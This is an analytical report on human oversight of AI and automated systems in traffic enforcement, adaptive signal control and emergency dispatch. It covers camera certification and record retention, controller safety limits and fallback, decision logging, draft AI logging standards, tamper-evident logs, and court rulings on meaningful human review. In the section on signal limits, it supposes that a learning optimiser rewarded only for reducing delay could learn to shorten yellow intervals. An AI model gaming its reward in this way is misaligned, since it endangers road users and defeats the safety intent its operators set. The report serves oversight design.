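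California lets a driver contest a notice of violation three times. The first review is free, and the city must give a reason if it upholds the notice. An independent examiner then holds a hearing, and the city may not tie the examiner's pay or performance evaluation to the number of violations upheld. After that, the driver can pay $25 to have a court hear the case afresh. But at the examiner's hearing, the city can establish the violation with the notice, the photograph of the number plate and the registration record. The employee who issued the notice need not attend, so the driver may never get to ask what they checked.

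### What a certificate for the machine covers

The same laws are much more exact about checking the equipment. In New York City, a camera must pass a self-test on each day of use. The operator signs a log stating when and where they set it up and that it passed the test before producing any images. An independent laboratory calibrates it every year. California's cities must inspect each system at least every 60 days and have an independent laboratory calibrate it yearly. Each notice must include verification of the latest calibration.

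A driver in Virginia who contests a speeding summons from a vendor's camera can ask for proof of calibration. The vendor must send it within 10 days or pay a $1,000 penalty. The statutory section requires calibration only for speed cameras, so a case from a stop-sign or pedestrian-crossing system depends almost entirely on the sworn certificate.

India's rule covers a wider range of devices, including speed guns, number-plate readers, body cameras and any other technology a state specifies. A state authority must certify that the device is "accurate and operating properly" and renew the certificate each year. "Accurate" has a fairly clear meaning for a speed gun, but for software that detects phones it could refer to false positives or false negatives, and the rule limits neither.

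Yearly renewal also works poorly for software. If the vendor updates the detection model in March, a certificate signed in January describes a system that is no longer running. The state could solve this by recording the software version on the certificate and requiring a new test after each significant update, but the rule requires neither.

There is some sign of dispute in India over how consistently states use electronic enforcement. A member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, asked whether the government knew that the lack of a standard procedure had led to uneven implementation (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, cited Rule 167A in his answer. The member's claim does not establish that enforcement is uneven.

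Article 41 in China requires both a legal and a technical review of monitoring equipment. The authority must ensure that the equipment meets the relevant standards, that its placement is reasonable and clearly marked, and that the public knows where it is. The review covers more than calibration because an accurate camera can still enforce a speed limit whose sign is hidden from drivers.

### How long the records last

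The laws distinguish between images that lead to a fine and images that do not.

| | Image that leads to a fine | Image that does not | Equipment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Until the penalty is collected or the case ends | Purged 21 days after capture | No fixed period |
| New York City | Until the case ends or one year after the notice, whichever is later | No period given | Daily logs until the camera's permanent removal or the end of all its cases, whichever is later |
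| California pilot | Up to 60 days after the case ends | Destroyed within five business days | At least 180 days after the system's permanent removal |
| China | Archived, no period given in Article 47 | No separate rule in Article 47 | No period given in Article 41 |
| India | Until the challan is disposed of | No period given in the provisions on footage | Certificate renewed yearly |

The Indian retention period comes from a report in the magazine Swarajya on the road ministry's notification. The notification also gives enforcement agencies 15 days to send the driver a notice.

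The short American retention periods limit the time for review. A California city has 15 calendar days to issue a notice, but it must destroy any photograph that does not lead to one, and do so within five business days of taking it, so the employee reviewing the photograph seems to have only five business days to decide. One subsection of Virginia's law gives the police 30 days to issue a summons. Another requires them to purge the images after 21 days if they have not issued one, so police who waited until day 25 should already have destroyed their evidence.

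Deletion also makes the reviewers' work harder to check. California's speed cameras photograph vehicles they measure at 11 mph or more over the limit, so the images that the city destroys after five business days are mostly ones in which the system found a violation but no notice followed. An auditor who arrives a month later cannot use those images to check whether reviewers reject the right cases, or whether one camera produces far more incorrect flags than the others.

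A city could count the rejections without keeping any photographs. New York comes closest to requiring this. Its annual report must include both the number of violations the cameras recorded and the number of notices the city issued. The difference between the two is the number of cases that were dropped, but the report need not break that figure down, so technicians' rejections would be mixed up with unreadable plates and emergency vehicles. Adding a reason code to each rejected case would separate them cheaply.

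On paper, China has the broadest logging duty. Article 47 requires authorities to record and archive the whole process of a penalty, including the opening of the case, evidence, review, decision and enforcement. This would cover the human steps for which the American laws require only a signature. The article does not expressly cover the software version or the confidence score for a flag, and an authority might comply with a form that records only that a review took place.

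### Stopping a camera and auditing the programme

These laws make it fairly easy to reject one image but include few rules for switching off a camera that keeps producing bad ones. New York's daily self-test is the firmest control, because the city may not use a camera on a day when the camera has not passed. A vehicle owner can also defend a case by showing that the camera was malfunctioning. Virginia requires each agency to have an emergency action plan for problems including malfunctions, but lets the agency decide what the plan contains.

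California has a different kind of stopping rule, based on whether a speed camera reduces speeding. A city must shut down a camera after 18 months at one location unless speeding has fallen by one of three measures, such as a 20% drop in vehicles going 10 mph or more over the limit. The city can keep it longer if it adds traffic-calming features such as speed humps. An inaccurate camera would pass the test if it reduced speeding enough.

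Both states also begin with warnings, which last 30 days for each new speed camera in Virginia and 60 days in California. These periods would be a good time to measure false positives, since a mistaken warning carries no fine, but neither law requires the agency to do so.

Virginia provides for the strongest outside check. Agencies must certify their compliance every year and let the state's highways or motor-vehicle commissioner inspect and audit all records about the system. They must also report how many summonses courts dismissed and what share of passing vehicles received a summons. A sudden rise in that share could reveal a faulty camera. However, auditors cannot inspect most of the rejected cases, because agencies will have deleted them under the 21-day rule.

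In California, each city writes its own auditing and oversight provisions into a public use policy, so the law does not guarantee an outside auditor. In the fifth year, the city must report how many notices were dismissed at each stage of appeal. That figure omits drivers who paid a mistaken $50 fine because contesting it was too much trouble.

### Rules that reach beyond cameras

The camera laws do not cover signal timing or the ranking of emergency calls. Other instruments are more general. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is binding law, and it counts a person as having taken part in a decision only if their involvement was meaningful. A signature on a certificate may not be enough. In the US, Memorandum M-25-21 on high-impact AI applies to federal agencies, but not to the cities and states that run most of the country's traffic lights.

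Montana's 2025 law on critical infrastructure controlled by AI and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, are both binding. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies published non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers, such as traffic signal controllers, that run physical equipment.

The camera laws compare as follows.

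| Jurisdiction | Approval before a fine | Ability to stop the system | Logging duty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Yes, by sworn certificate; standards only for some zones | Malfunction plan, contents left to the agency | Records sufficient for yearly reporting | State commissioners may inspect and audit all records |
| New York City | Yes, by sworn certificate; no standard for the review | No use without a passed self-test that day | Signed daily set-up log | Independent laboratory tests the camera; the city reports on itself |
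| California pilot | Yes, by a city employee; each city sets the standard | Shutdown after 18 months if speeding has not fallen, with exceptions | Inspection and calibration records | Independent laboratory tests the camera; each city sets its own audit rules |
| China | Yes, the authority must review the record; standard for the image only | No stop rule in Article 41 | Whole process recorded and archived | Article 41 does not require an outside reviewer |
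| India | Not in the provisions on devices and footage | Device needs a current yearly certificate | Place, date and time stamped on footage | State authority certifies the device |

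## Technical specifications for signal limits and event logs

Nobody can approve each green light in advance at an adaptive junction, so engineers set limits that the optimiser cannot break and conditions under which the junction stops using it. They rely on a log to find out afterwards what happened.

### What the signal controller refuses to do

Engineers divide the signal cycle into phases, each serving a movement such as northbound traffic. The signal controller stores timings for every phase, and the optimiser normally works within them.

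The minimum green gives the drivers at the front time to react and get moving. Without it, an optimiser that recalculates every second could end a green after two seconds because a larger group of vehicles had appeared on another road. The maximum green stops one phase from holding up the others indefinitely.

Pedestrian timing often determines how short a green can be. Suppose a crossing is 14 metres long and engineers assume a walking speed of 1 metre per second. When the walk signal ends, the controller must allow another 14 seconds for anyone who has just stepped off the kerb. With a 7-second walk signal, the total is 21 seconds, and traffic moving parallel to the crossing usually keeps its green for most of that time. Someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second needs 20 seconds, so they will get across if they leave when the walk signal starts, but will still be in the road when the time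 runs out if they leave as it ends.

Engineers calculate the yellow interval from the distance a car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 46 metres. A driver slightly closer than that when the light changes cannot stop in time. At a steady speed, the car takes about 3.3 seconds to reach the stop line, so the yellow should last at least that long. An all-red interval then holds every approach at red while the car clears the junction. If the car has to travel 23 metres, including its own length, that takes about 1.7 seconds.

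Both intervals depend on speed and distance, not on queues, so there is no good reason for the optimiser to change them. But a shorter yellow leaves more green in each cycle, so a learning system rewarded only for reducing delay could learn to shorten it. The safest arrangement is to keep these intervals in the controller, where the optimiser cannot write to them.

The controller also stores a list of phases that must never be green together. If the optimiser sends a command for northbound and eastbound greens at once, the controller rejects it. The conflict monitor repeats this check independently, so the check still works if a fault in the controller's software has corrupted the list.

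US cities often write such limits into the contract when they buy an adaptive system. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, first published in 2012, provides sample requirements. The city sets a minimum and a maximum for each phase at each controller, and the system must stay within them. The system also may not prevent the controller from using phase timings that the city has set as policy.

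Other sample requirements let a city forbid the system to skip a particular phase at certain times of day or when an external input is active. A city could use these to guarantee a school crossing between 8 and 9 in the morning. But others in the same list let the system skip a phase when traffic is light or the cycle is short. A city has to choose among them for each junction, and one that copies the list without choosing could buy a system that is allowed to skip the crossing it wanted to protect.

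The document influences how agencies buy systems, but it is not binding by itself, and FHWA says it is not a standard, specification or regulation. According to FHWA, any intelligent transport project that uses federal money needs a systems engineering analysis. The model documents give cities a ready-made way to do one. FHWA reports in later guidance that US agencies have installed more than 100 adaptive systems since 2010, and that many of those agencies used the documents to buy them.

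### Fallback and operator override

An optimiser that loses its detectors may keep issuing legal commands for traffic that is no longer there. The FHWA requirements therefore list failures after which the system must stop operating adaptively, including failure of the adaptive equipment, a communications link or a detector that the city has named. The city can also set a maximum number of failed detectors for a single controller or a group of junctions.

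After such a failure, the junction falls back to a time-of-day plan or to isolated free operation, in which the controller responds to its own detectors without coordinating with its neighbours. Under the model document, this switch should not disrupt traffic. That is difficult because a sudden change of plan at one junction can send a platoon of cars into a red light at the next.

Suppose a junction has twelve detectors, two of them on a side road, and the city sets the threshold for fallback at three failures. If both side-road detectors fail, the junction stays in adaptive mode while the optimiser has no information about that road. The city can avoid this by naming those two detectors individually in the fallback rule. Fallback also works only if the system recognises the failure. A camera with a dirty lens that counts three cars out of ten still sends data, so the system may treat it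 as healthy.

An operator can override adaptive control for one group of signals or for the whole system. Under another sample requirement, an external system, such as software that manages traffic across a whole corridor, can order the same change. The lights may behave identically in both cases, so the log needs to record whether a person or another program gave the command.

An override button is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to press it. Under the FHWA list, the system should detect repeated phase failures, in which a green ends before all the waiting vehicles get through, and alter its operation to reduce them. The optimiser therefore makes the first attempt to fix a problem it may have caused. A city can also set an alarm to alert someone in the traffic management centre after, say, three failed greens in a row. It could set a second alarm for pedestrians who have waited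 more than two minutes. Operators would ignore the alarms if there were too many, so the thresholds need testing on ordinary traffic first.

### Errors that stay within the limits

The limits work well against commands that are dangerous at the moment the lights change, but they do much less to prevent commands that are safe individually and become unfair or harmful when the system repeats them.

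| Error in the AI's command | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | The controller, then the conflict monitor |
| A green that ends after two seconds | Minimum green |
| A green that ends while people are crossing | Pedestrian clearance |
| A skipped crossing phase | A no-skip rule, if the city has set one |
| A very long wait on a side road | Nothing, if every green stays within its minimum and maximum |
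| An ambulance held in a queue | Nothing, unless the vehicle requests preemption and the junction receives the request |

A system can give a side road too little green time without breaking a rule. Suppose the cycle lasts 120 seconds and the optimiser always gives the side road its minimum green of 7 seconds. About three cars get through each cycle, or 90 an hour. If 150 cars arrive every hour, the queue grows by 60 cars an hour. After half an hour, 30 cars are waiting, and the last one needs ten more cycles, or 20 minutes, to get through. During this time the controller accepts every command, and nothing triggers the conflict monitor.

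The city could raise the side road's minimum to 15 seconds, which would let six or seven cars through per cycle and clear the queue. But this would also hold up the main road at night, when the side road may be almost empty. If engineers narrow all the limits far enough, the optimiser can do little more than follow a fixed plan. Counting how often each limit changes a command would help them judge how wide to set it, and researchers have made this count for an AI system on a motorway. A limit that never changes a command may be too loose, and one that does so in every cycle may point to a fault in the optimiser or the limit.

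### What a controller log records

Harmful commands can pass every limit, so engineers need records to find them. Calls for recorders at signals followed a 1995 collision at a level crossing, but for years each manufacturer stored its data in its own format. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues, 2012) gave the industry a common list of numbered event codes. Engineers from Indiana's transport department and the manufacturers Econolite, Peek and Siemens helped write it, which helps explain why other manufacturers adopted it too.

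Each line of a high-resolution log contains a time to the nearest tenth of a second, an event code and a parameter, such as the phase or detector number. The following invented log shows a junction changing from green on the main road (phase 2) to green on the side road (phase 4).

| Time | Code | Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:14:02.3 | 82 | 11 | Detector 11, on the side road, switches on |
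| 08:14:02.3 | 43 | 4 | The controller registers a call for phase 4 |
| 08:14:31.0 | 6 | 2 | A force-off ends the green on phase 2 |
| 08:14:31.0 | 8 | 2 | Yellow begins on phase 2 |
| 08:14:34.3 | 10 | 2 | The all-red interval begins |
| 08:14:36.0 | 1 | 4 | Green begins on phase 4 |

An engineer can work out from these six lines that the yellow lasted 3.3 seconds and the all-red interval lasted 1.7 seconds, as the earlier calculation requires. She can also see that the first driver on the side road waited 33.7 seconds.

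With a month of these log lines, she could find the side road that gets too little green time, because its greens would all last exactly 7 seconds while its detectors stayed on. The Colorado Department of Transportation has a public website that uses these event codes and offers reports on pedestrian delay and preemption for individual junctions. Residents can use such reports to check a complaint about waiting times without asking the city for its files.

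Some differences between manufacturers remained after the common codes were introduced. Engineers found, for example, that controllers recorded repeated presses of a pedestrian button inconsistently, which could distort comparisons of waiting times between two junctions. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Li, Hainen and colleagues, 2020) updated the list after meetings with agencies and manufacturers, but made only minor changes to three codes.

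### What to add for an AI decision

The log above shows that a force-off ended the main road's green, but not where the order came from or why. An optimiser, a fixed plan or an operator in the traffic management centre could have produced the same six lines. If it was the optimiser, the engineer cannot tell how many vehicles it had counted, or whether a limit had delayed the change it ordered.

A decision log for this phase change would need at least five more fields.

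| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 vehicles approaching on the main road, 1 waiting on the side road; no data from one side-road camera since 08:09 |
| Model version | Optimiser 5.2, with the city's settings of 3 March |
| Proposed action | End phase 2 at 08:14:24.0 |
| Limit applied | Pedestrian clearance delayed the change until 08:14:31.0 |
| Operator action | None; no alarm shown |

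In the controller log, the event looked like a normal response to a car on the side road. The example entries in the decision log show that the optimiser had been working without one camera for five minutes, that pedestrian clearance had prevented it from changing the lights seven seconds too early, and that nobody in the control room had a chance to intervene.

Logging the model version is of limited use unless the vendor keeps that version runnable. An engineer can then feed the recorded inputs into optimiser 5.2 and check whether it proposes the same action. Next, she can fill in the missing camera data and run it again. If the proposal changes, the missing data probably caused the problem. Otherwise, she should check the model or its settings.

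Logging every decision takes little storage, even for a system that decides every second, though vendors may object to the volume of data. At 2 kilobytes per decision, a junction would generate about 173 megabytes a day. Fifty junctions would produce roughly 1.6 terabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Video would take far more space, but the log can record the counts that the software extracts from it and keep footage only from around alarms and crashes.

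A city that still wants a smaller log would do better to keep a random sample of all decisions, plus every decision in which a limit applied or somebody had waited longer than a set time. Recording only the decisions that change the lights would be a mistake, because a long series of decisions to leave the lights as they are can keep people on a side road waiting.

### Draft standards for AI logs and oversight

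Standards bodies are now writing more general rules for such logs. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that the European body is adopting in parallel. It groups the triggers for a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors and unusual inputs, and monitoring triggers include model drift, in which a model's performance changes as conditions move away from those it was trained on.

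According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. With traffic signals, for example, a city may discover only after a winter that it needs to record whether snow had covered its cameras. The contract should therefore let the city add log fields later without buying a new system.

CEN's committee on AI is also writing a European standard to support the AI Act's logging duties. The draft first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-1, counts an expected change that does not occur as an "event". This would include a crossing phase that never came after someone pressed the button, which a log that recorded only changes of state might omit.

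The same draft ties how long logs must be kept to the kind of harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until people can identify and attribute the harm. For a dispatch system, this could mean years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

The draft defines traceability more narrowly. For the purposes of Article 12, it means that a provider or authority can use the logs to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The optimiser that starved the side road could pass that test easily, because it was the correct version and was doing what its vendor had sold it to do. An engineer could confirm this from the logs without learning why a particular driver waited 20 minutes.

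Requirements for recording human decisions also remain uneven. The first part has a separate clause on the people involved in a review, but only for remote biometric identification. For traffic and dispatch systems, a record of what the operator did would depend more on the human-oversight triggers in ISO/IEC 24970, which the European draft references. A buyer who needs to know which call-taker rejected a priority should require that field in the contract rather than wait for the standard.

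A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, includes headings on the time a person has to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Adaptive signals are a clear example of such cases. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. An adaptive junction would probably need both alerts and retrospective review.

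It also has functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but nobody can undo the effect of a green light once cars have entered the junction. For signals, a city should therefore rely on preventing bad commands and reaching a safe state quickly.

None of these drafts yet gives a supplier a legal advantage. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the German version as a final draft. CEN opened the logging draft, prEN 18229-1, for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. DIN accepted comments on the human-oversight draft until 7 October 2026.

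After each standard is published, the European Commission must review it and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before products that comply with it are presumed to meet the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If CEN keeps to its publication date, the Commission and suppliers will have about six months before the AI Act's duties for high-risk traffic and dispatch systems begin in December 2027.

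To save time, CEN and its sister body CENELEC decided to let a draft skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If this happens with the logging draft, a city that objects to the gap on operator decisions may have to wait for a second edition.

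### Logs of emergency calls

US emergency services have had a more specific logging standard for several years, the National Emergency Number Association's (NENA) i3 standard for next-generation 911. Next-generation 911 carries calls, texts and video over internet-based networks. The American National Standards Institute approved version 3 of i3 in October 2021 (Nussman, 2021, *ANSI Approves NENA's i3 Standard for Next Generation 9-1-1*).

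The standard includes a Logging Service that every part of the emergency network uses. It records all significant steps in processing a call, including those outside the call centre, according to NIEM's *NENA Logging Services*, a US government summary. Each entry is a LogEvent, which NENA defines as a standardised data object containing information about a processing event. An investigator can search the entries by type and by start and end time through the *Logging Service* interface, and could use this to find out whether a delay arose before the call reached the centre or after somebody answered it.

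It is less clear whether an AI's suggestion gets logged. A proposed priority seems to be a "significant step" in processing a call, especially if it decides who gets the next free ambulance. But a vendor could treat it as an internal calculation and send only the final priority to the Logging Service. The log would then show that a call was low priority, but not whether the software or the call-taker set that priority. A centre that buys AI triage should require the vendor to log the suggestion, the model version and the call-taker's response as separate events, each linked to the same call.

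The dispatch log should include call audio as well as events. The Illinois State Police describe event logging and media recording as separate parts of the logging service in their document on the state's 911 system. Checking a triage system requires both. For example, the event log can show that the software raised no alert for cardiac arrest, but only the recording can show whether the caller said that the patient was not breathing.

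NENA's *Logging Service* specification allows each agency to run its own logging service or share one, so the records of an incident involving several agencies may be spread across several services. An investigator can find each agency's service through a directory record that gives its address, but still needs permission to read the records.

### Clocks, alterations and access

When an investigator combines logs from different machines, a small difference between their clocks can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an optimiser sends a command at 08:14:30.9 and the controller acts on it a tenth of a second later. If the controller's clock is two seconds behind, it records the change at 08:14:29.0. The lights appear to have changed before the optimiser sent the command, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the controller acted by itself.

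Tenth-of-a-second time stamps do not prevent this, because the clock itself can be wrong. An ordinary electronic clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, the length of the whole all-red interval in the example above. Cities can correct the drift with a network time service or a satellite receiver. Each machine should also log the size of every correction so an investigator can adjust older entries.

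After a serious crash, the company that supplied the optimiser may be able to deliberately alter its log. One way to detect this is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short code, or hash, from each entry and stores it in the next one. If anyone alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the copy in the entry after it.

The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a specification for AI logs that combines hash chains with digital signatures and copies stored in an outside register. The group's press release is weak evidence that the product works as claimed, but the techniques are well established. The outside copy matters most because a vendor that controls the whole chain could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. If the vendor has to send the latest hash to the city every hour, the city can detect changes to any entry more than an hour old.

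A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true or reveal an event that the software never logged. If a faulty camera counted one car when twelve were waiting, the chain would preserve the wrong count. The controller's own log offers a partial check on both problems, provided that the optimiser's vendor cannot edit it. For example, if the controller recorded a force-off at 08:14:31.0 but the optimiser's log contains no command near that time, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

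For many cities, a simpler protection would be enough, in which the vendor's system sends a copy of each log entry directly to a server that the vendor cannot change. This also solves most of the problems that arise when the vendor runs the optimiser on its own computers, because the city no longer has to request its records from a company that may be defending itself. The contract should require a documented format, since a log that only the vendor's software can open is of little use to an outside investigator.

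Retention rules should differ for signal logs and emergency dispatch logs. Signal logs usually contain counts and timings, not personal data, so a city can keep several years of them cheaply and compare one winter with the next. Emergency logs contain health information and recordings of people in distress. A dispatch centre may have good reason to keep them just as long, but it should restrict who can open them and record each access.

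The contract also has to require the vendor to hand over its logs and keep the software versions it ran available for testing after the contract ends. If the city changes vendors in June, a lawsuit over a crash in March may still depend on the old optimiser's log and the version running at the time. With only the log, the city may have no practical way to check the optimiser's decision.

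## What courts have accepted as review and as a record

Laws on camera fines often require a person to approve each fine but seldom say how carefully that person must check it. Judges have settled part of that question in disputes about red-light cameras, credit scores and drivers whom Uber removed from its app. German judges have also decided whether to convict a driver on a speed reading when the device has not kept the sensor data behind it. None of the rulings below concerns software that recognises a phone or a seatbelt, so they apply to those cameras only by analogy.

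### Two Florida cities and the same vendor

Florida law allows only police and specially trained traffic enforcement officers to issue red-light citations, but an authorised employee or agent may review the camera's images first. Hollywood and Aventura both hired American Traffic Solutions (ATS) to run their cameras and sort the images, and both ended up in court over how much sorting the law allows.

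In Hollywood, ATS looked at the images first and sent the city only those that it thought showed a violation. Under the contract, it stopped processing any image that it decided would not let the city prove its case. An officer viewed what ATS had sent and clicked "Accept". ATS then printed and mailed a notice to the car's owner. If the owner did not respond, ATS also produced the citation, which the officer never saw. ATS added a computer-generated signature and the officer's badge number, mailed the citation and sent the data to the court clerk.

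Eric Arem received one of these citations and asked for a trial, and the county court dismissed the case. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014). It held that the city had unlawfully delegated its police power, because ATS issued the citation and had "unfettered discretion" over which images the officer saw. In the court's view, the officer merely acquiesced in ATS's decision.

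The trial judge had found that the officer viewed the video and determined that a violation had taken place. More careful viewing would not have saved the citation, because she could choose only among the cases that a private company had picked for her.

Luis Torres Jimenez turned right on red at a junction in Aventura where a sign forbade it. He admitted this but argued that the city's camera programme was unlawful. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the city in Jimenez v. State (2018). The main differences were in the sorting, since Aventura's officers clicked the same "Accept" button and ATS did the printing and mailing there too.

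| | Hollywood | Aventura |
|---|---|---|
| Images ATS could hold back | Those it judged too weak to prove a violation | Those that clearly failed to show one under the city's written guidelines |
| Doubtful images | ATS decided | ATS had to send them to the police |
| Images held back | Never reached the city | Stayed in a database, with a reason for each that a police sergeant checked periodically |
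| What the officer did | Viewed the images ATS sent and clicked "Accept" | Logged in under a personal ID, examined the photographs, video and other data, and decided whether there was probable cause, as at the roadside |

The guidelines left ATS employees little to judge. For example, ATS offered the city four ways to define where a junction begins, and the city chose the painted stop line. An employee then only had to check whether the front tyres had crossed that line before the light turned red. The intermediate appeal court called this work clerical.

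ATS sent the police about 5,000 images a month and held back about 3,000. The officers approved between 65% and 70% of those they reviewed, so they rejected at least 1,500 a month. The courts took this as a sign that the officers did not automatically approve what ATS sent them.

It is less clear which of Aventura's safeguards a city must have. In its 2016 ruling, *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, the intermediate court relied on several of them together, including "a full, professional review by an identified officer". The Supreme Court's lead opinion allowed a vendor to review images for any purpose short of deciding probable cause, but it also tied its holding to written guidelines. Only three of the seven justices backed that opinion in full.

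Three other justices, in an opinion by Charles Canady, would have let a vendor screen images "in any way the local government sees fit" (WGCU News, 2018), as long as the vendor did not issue citations. The seventh justice agreed only with the result, so no majority required written guidelines, although a city that has them is in a much safer legal position.

The Supreme Court disapproved the Hollywood ruling only where it conflicted with the Court's own decision. A contract that lets the vendor issue citations would still be unlawful. A contract like Hollywood's, in which the vendor sorts images without guidelines but an officer looks at every image that leads to a fine, might now be upheld.

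### Applying the Florida rulings to a software flag

Both rulings interpret a single Florida law on red-light cameras. In the lower courts, Jimenez had also argued that the city had unlawfully delegated police power, but he did not pursue this before the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court's ruling is therefore mostly about what "review" means in that law, and a court elsewhere could reach a different result under different wording.

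The analogy with AI is also imperfect because Aventura gave its rules to people. A city can tell an employee to use the painted stop line, and a sergeant can check whether the employee did. The city cannot expect a neural network to follow a rule about what counts as holding a phone the way an employee would, but it can set the score above which the software sends an image to a person.

Suppose a camera photographs thousands of drivers, including 150 holding phones. With a high threshold, the software sends police 100 images, of which 90 show a phone, and misses the other 60 offenders. With a low threshold, it sends 400 images, of which 140 show a phone, and misses only 10 offenders. Aventura's rule that doubtful images go to the police would require a threshold closer to the low one, though officers would have 300 more images to review.

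The example also shows a weakness in using the approval rate as evidence of careful review. Officers who made no mistakes would approve 90% of the images with the high threshold and 35% with the low one. A court that saw only the two percentages might conclude that the officers with the 90% rate were rubber-stamping. An agency could test how carefully officers review by adding images it already knows show no offence and counting how many they approve.

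Aventura's programme also kept the images that ATS held back, which let its sergeant check why the vendor had rejected a case. If a city deleted such images, as Victoria generally must when its software rejects them, nobody could make that check. The city's programme would then resemble Hollywood's in that respect, except that software would reject the images instead of the vendor's staff.

Drivers are unlikely to force a city to keep these images. Jimenez complained that Aventura's sorting let other offenders escape, and the Florida Supreme Court compared him to a speeding driver who objects that the police did not stop others. That reasoning is fair to Jimenez, but it makes it hard for people who are fined to expose false negatives in court, so an auditor has to look for them.

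### When a score is already the decision

In Florida, a review counted if an officer made the final decision. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that a computer's output can be the decision even if someone else acts on it later.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse refused to intervene, and OQ went to court.

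In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU had to decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, covered the credit score itself. The court asked whether there was a decision, whether that decision was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was automated and a form of profiling. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The score therefore played a determining role, and producing it was itself an automated decision.

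The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody could have given OQ the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment applies to circumstances like those in the case. It neither forbids scoring nor sets a percentage above which reliance on a score becomes "strong". According to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, the German court still had to examine whether national law provided a suitable exception.

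A camera flag could meet the same test if reviewers fined nearly every driver whom the software flagged. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a reviewer can look at the photograph and see whether the driver is holding a phone or a wallet, while a bank employee has no way to check a score of 41%. The gap in protection is also smaller, because the police or road agency holds the image and can normally require its vendor to explain the software.

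Like Aventura's approval rate, "almost all cases" is a poor test for cameras, because careful reviewers will approve nearly every flag if the software is nearly always right. A court would need to know what the reviewers looked at and what they did with the doubtful images.

The judgment seems to apply better to emergency dispatch. Suppose a company's software listens to a call and gives it a low priority, and the dispatcher follows the software 99 times out of 100. She has a few seconds and may not know which words or sounds produced the result, so her position is much like the bank employee's. A wrong priority can also do far more harm than a refused loan. A service in that position should probably treat the software's priority as an automated decision and look for a legal basis, even though a person sends the ambulance.

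### Review that a court called symbolic

Uber's lawyers had a better argument than SCHUFA's, because when Uber's software found signs of fraud, members of a risk team in Kraków reviewed the findings before deciding whether to close the driver's account. Several drivers who lost their accounts sued in Amsterdam, arguing that the decisions were in reality automated.

The drivers lost at first. Uber explained that its team investigated each signal under internal protocols and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as showing meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

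On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in a note on the ruling by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court). Uber described a procedure that sounded thorough, but it could not show how its employees had influenced these decisions.

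WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and decided on the account after talking to them. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber also did not make clear what qualifications its reviewers had. Nobody had given the three drivers a chance to tell their side.

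The fourth driver's case went differently. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the judges considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. This standard is low in one respect, because an interviewer can hear the driver's account and still follow the software's suggestion without weighing it. But an interview at least gives the reviewer information that the software did not have.

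Uber lost for lack of proof, so the ruling does not establish that two reviewers are too few or that every decision needs an interview. An agency that issues camera fines can answer the questions Uber could not if its decision log shows who reviewed each image, their training, how long they had the image open, what they could see and how often they rejected a flag. With only a written procedure and a list of approvals, the agency would be in roughly Uber's position.

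Interviewing every driver before issuing a fine would be impractical. An agency could instead send the driver the photograph, invite a reply before the fine becomes final, and require a reviewer to read any reply. This would catch some errors that reviewers could not detect from the image alone, such as fining a driver who was holding a medical device.

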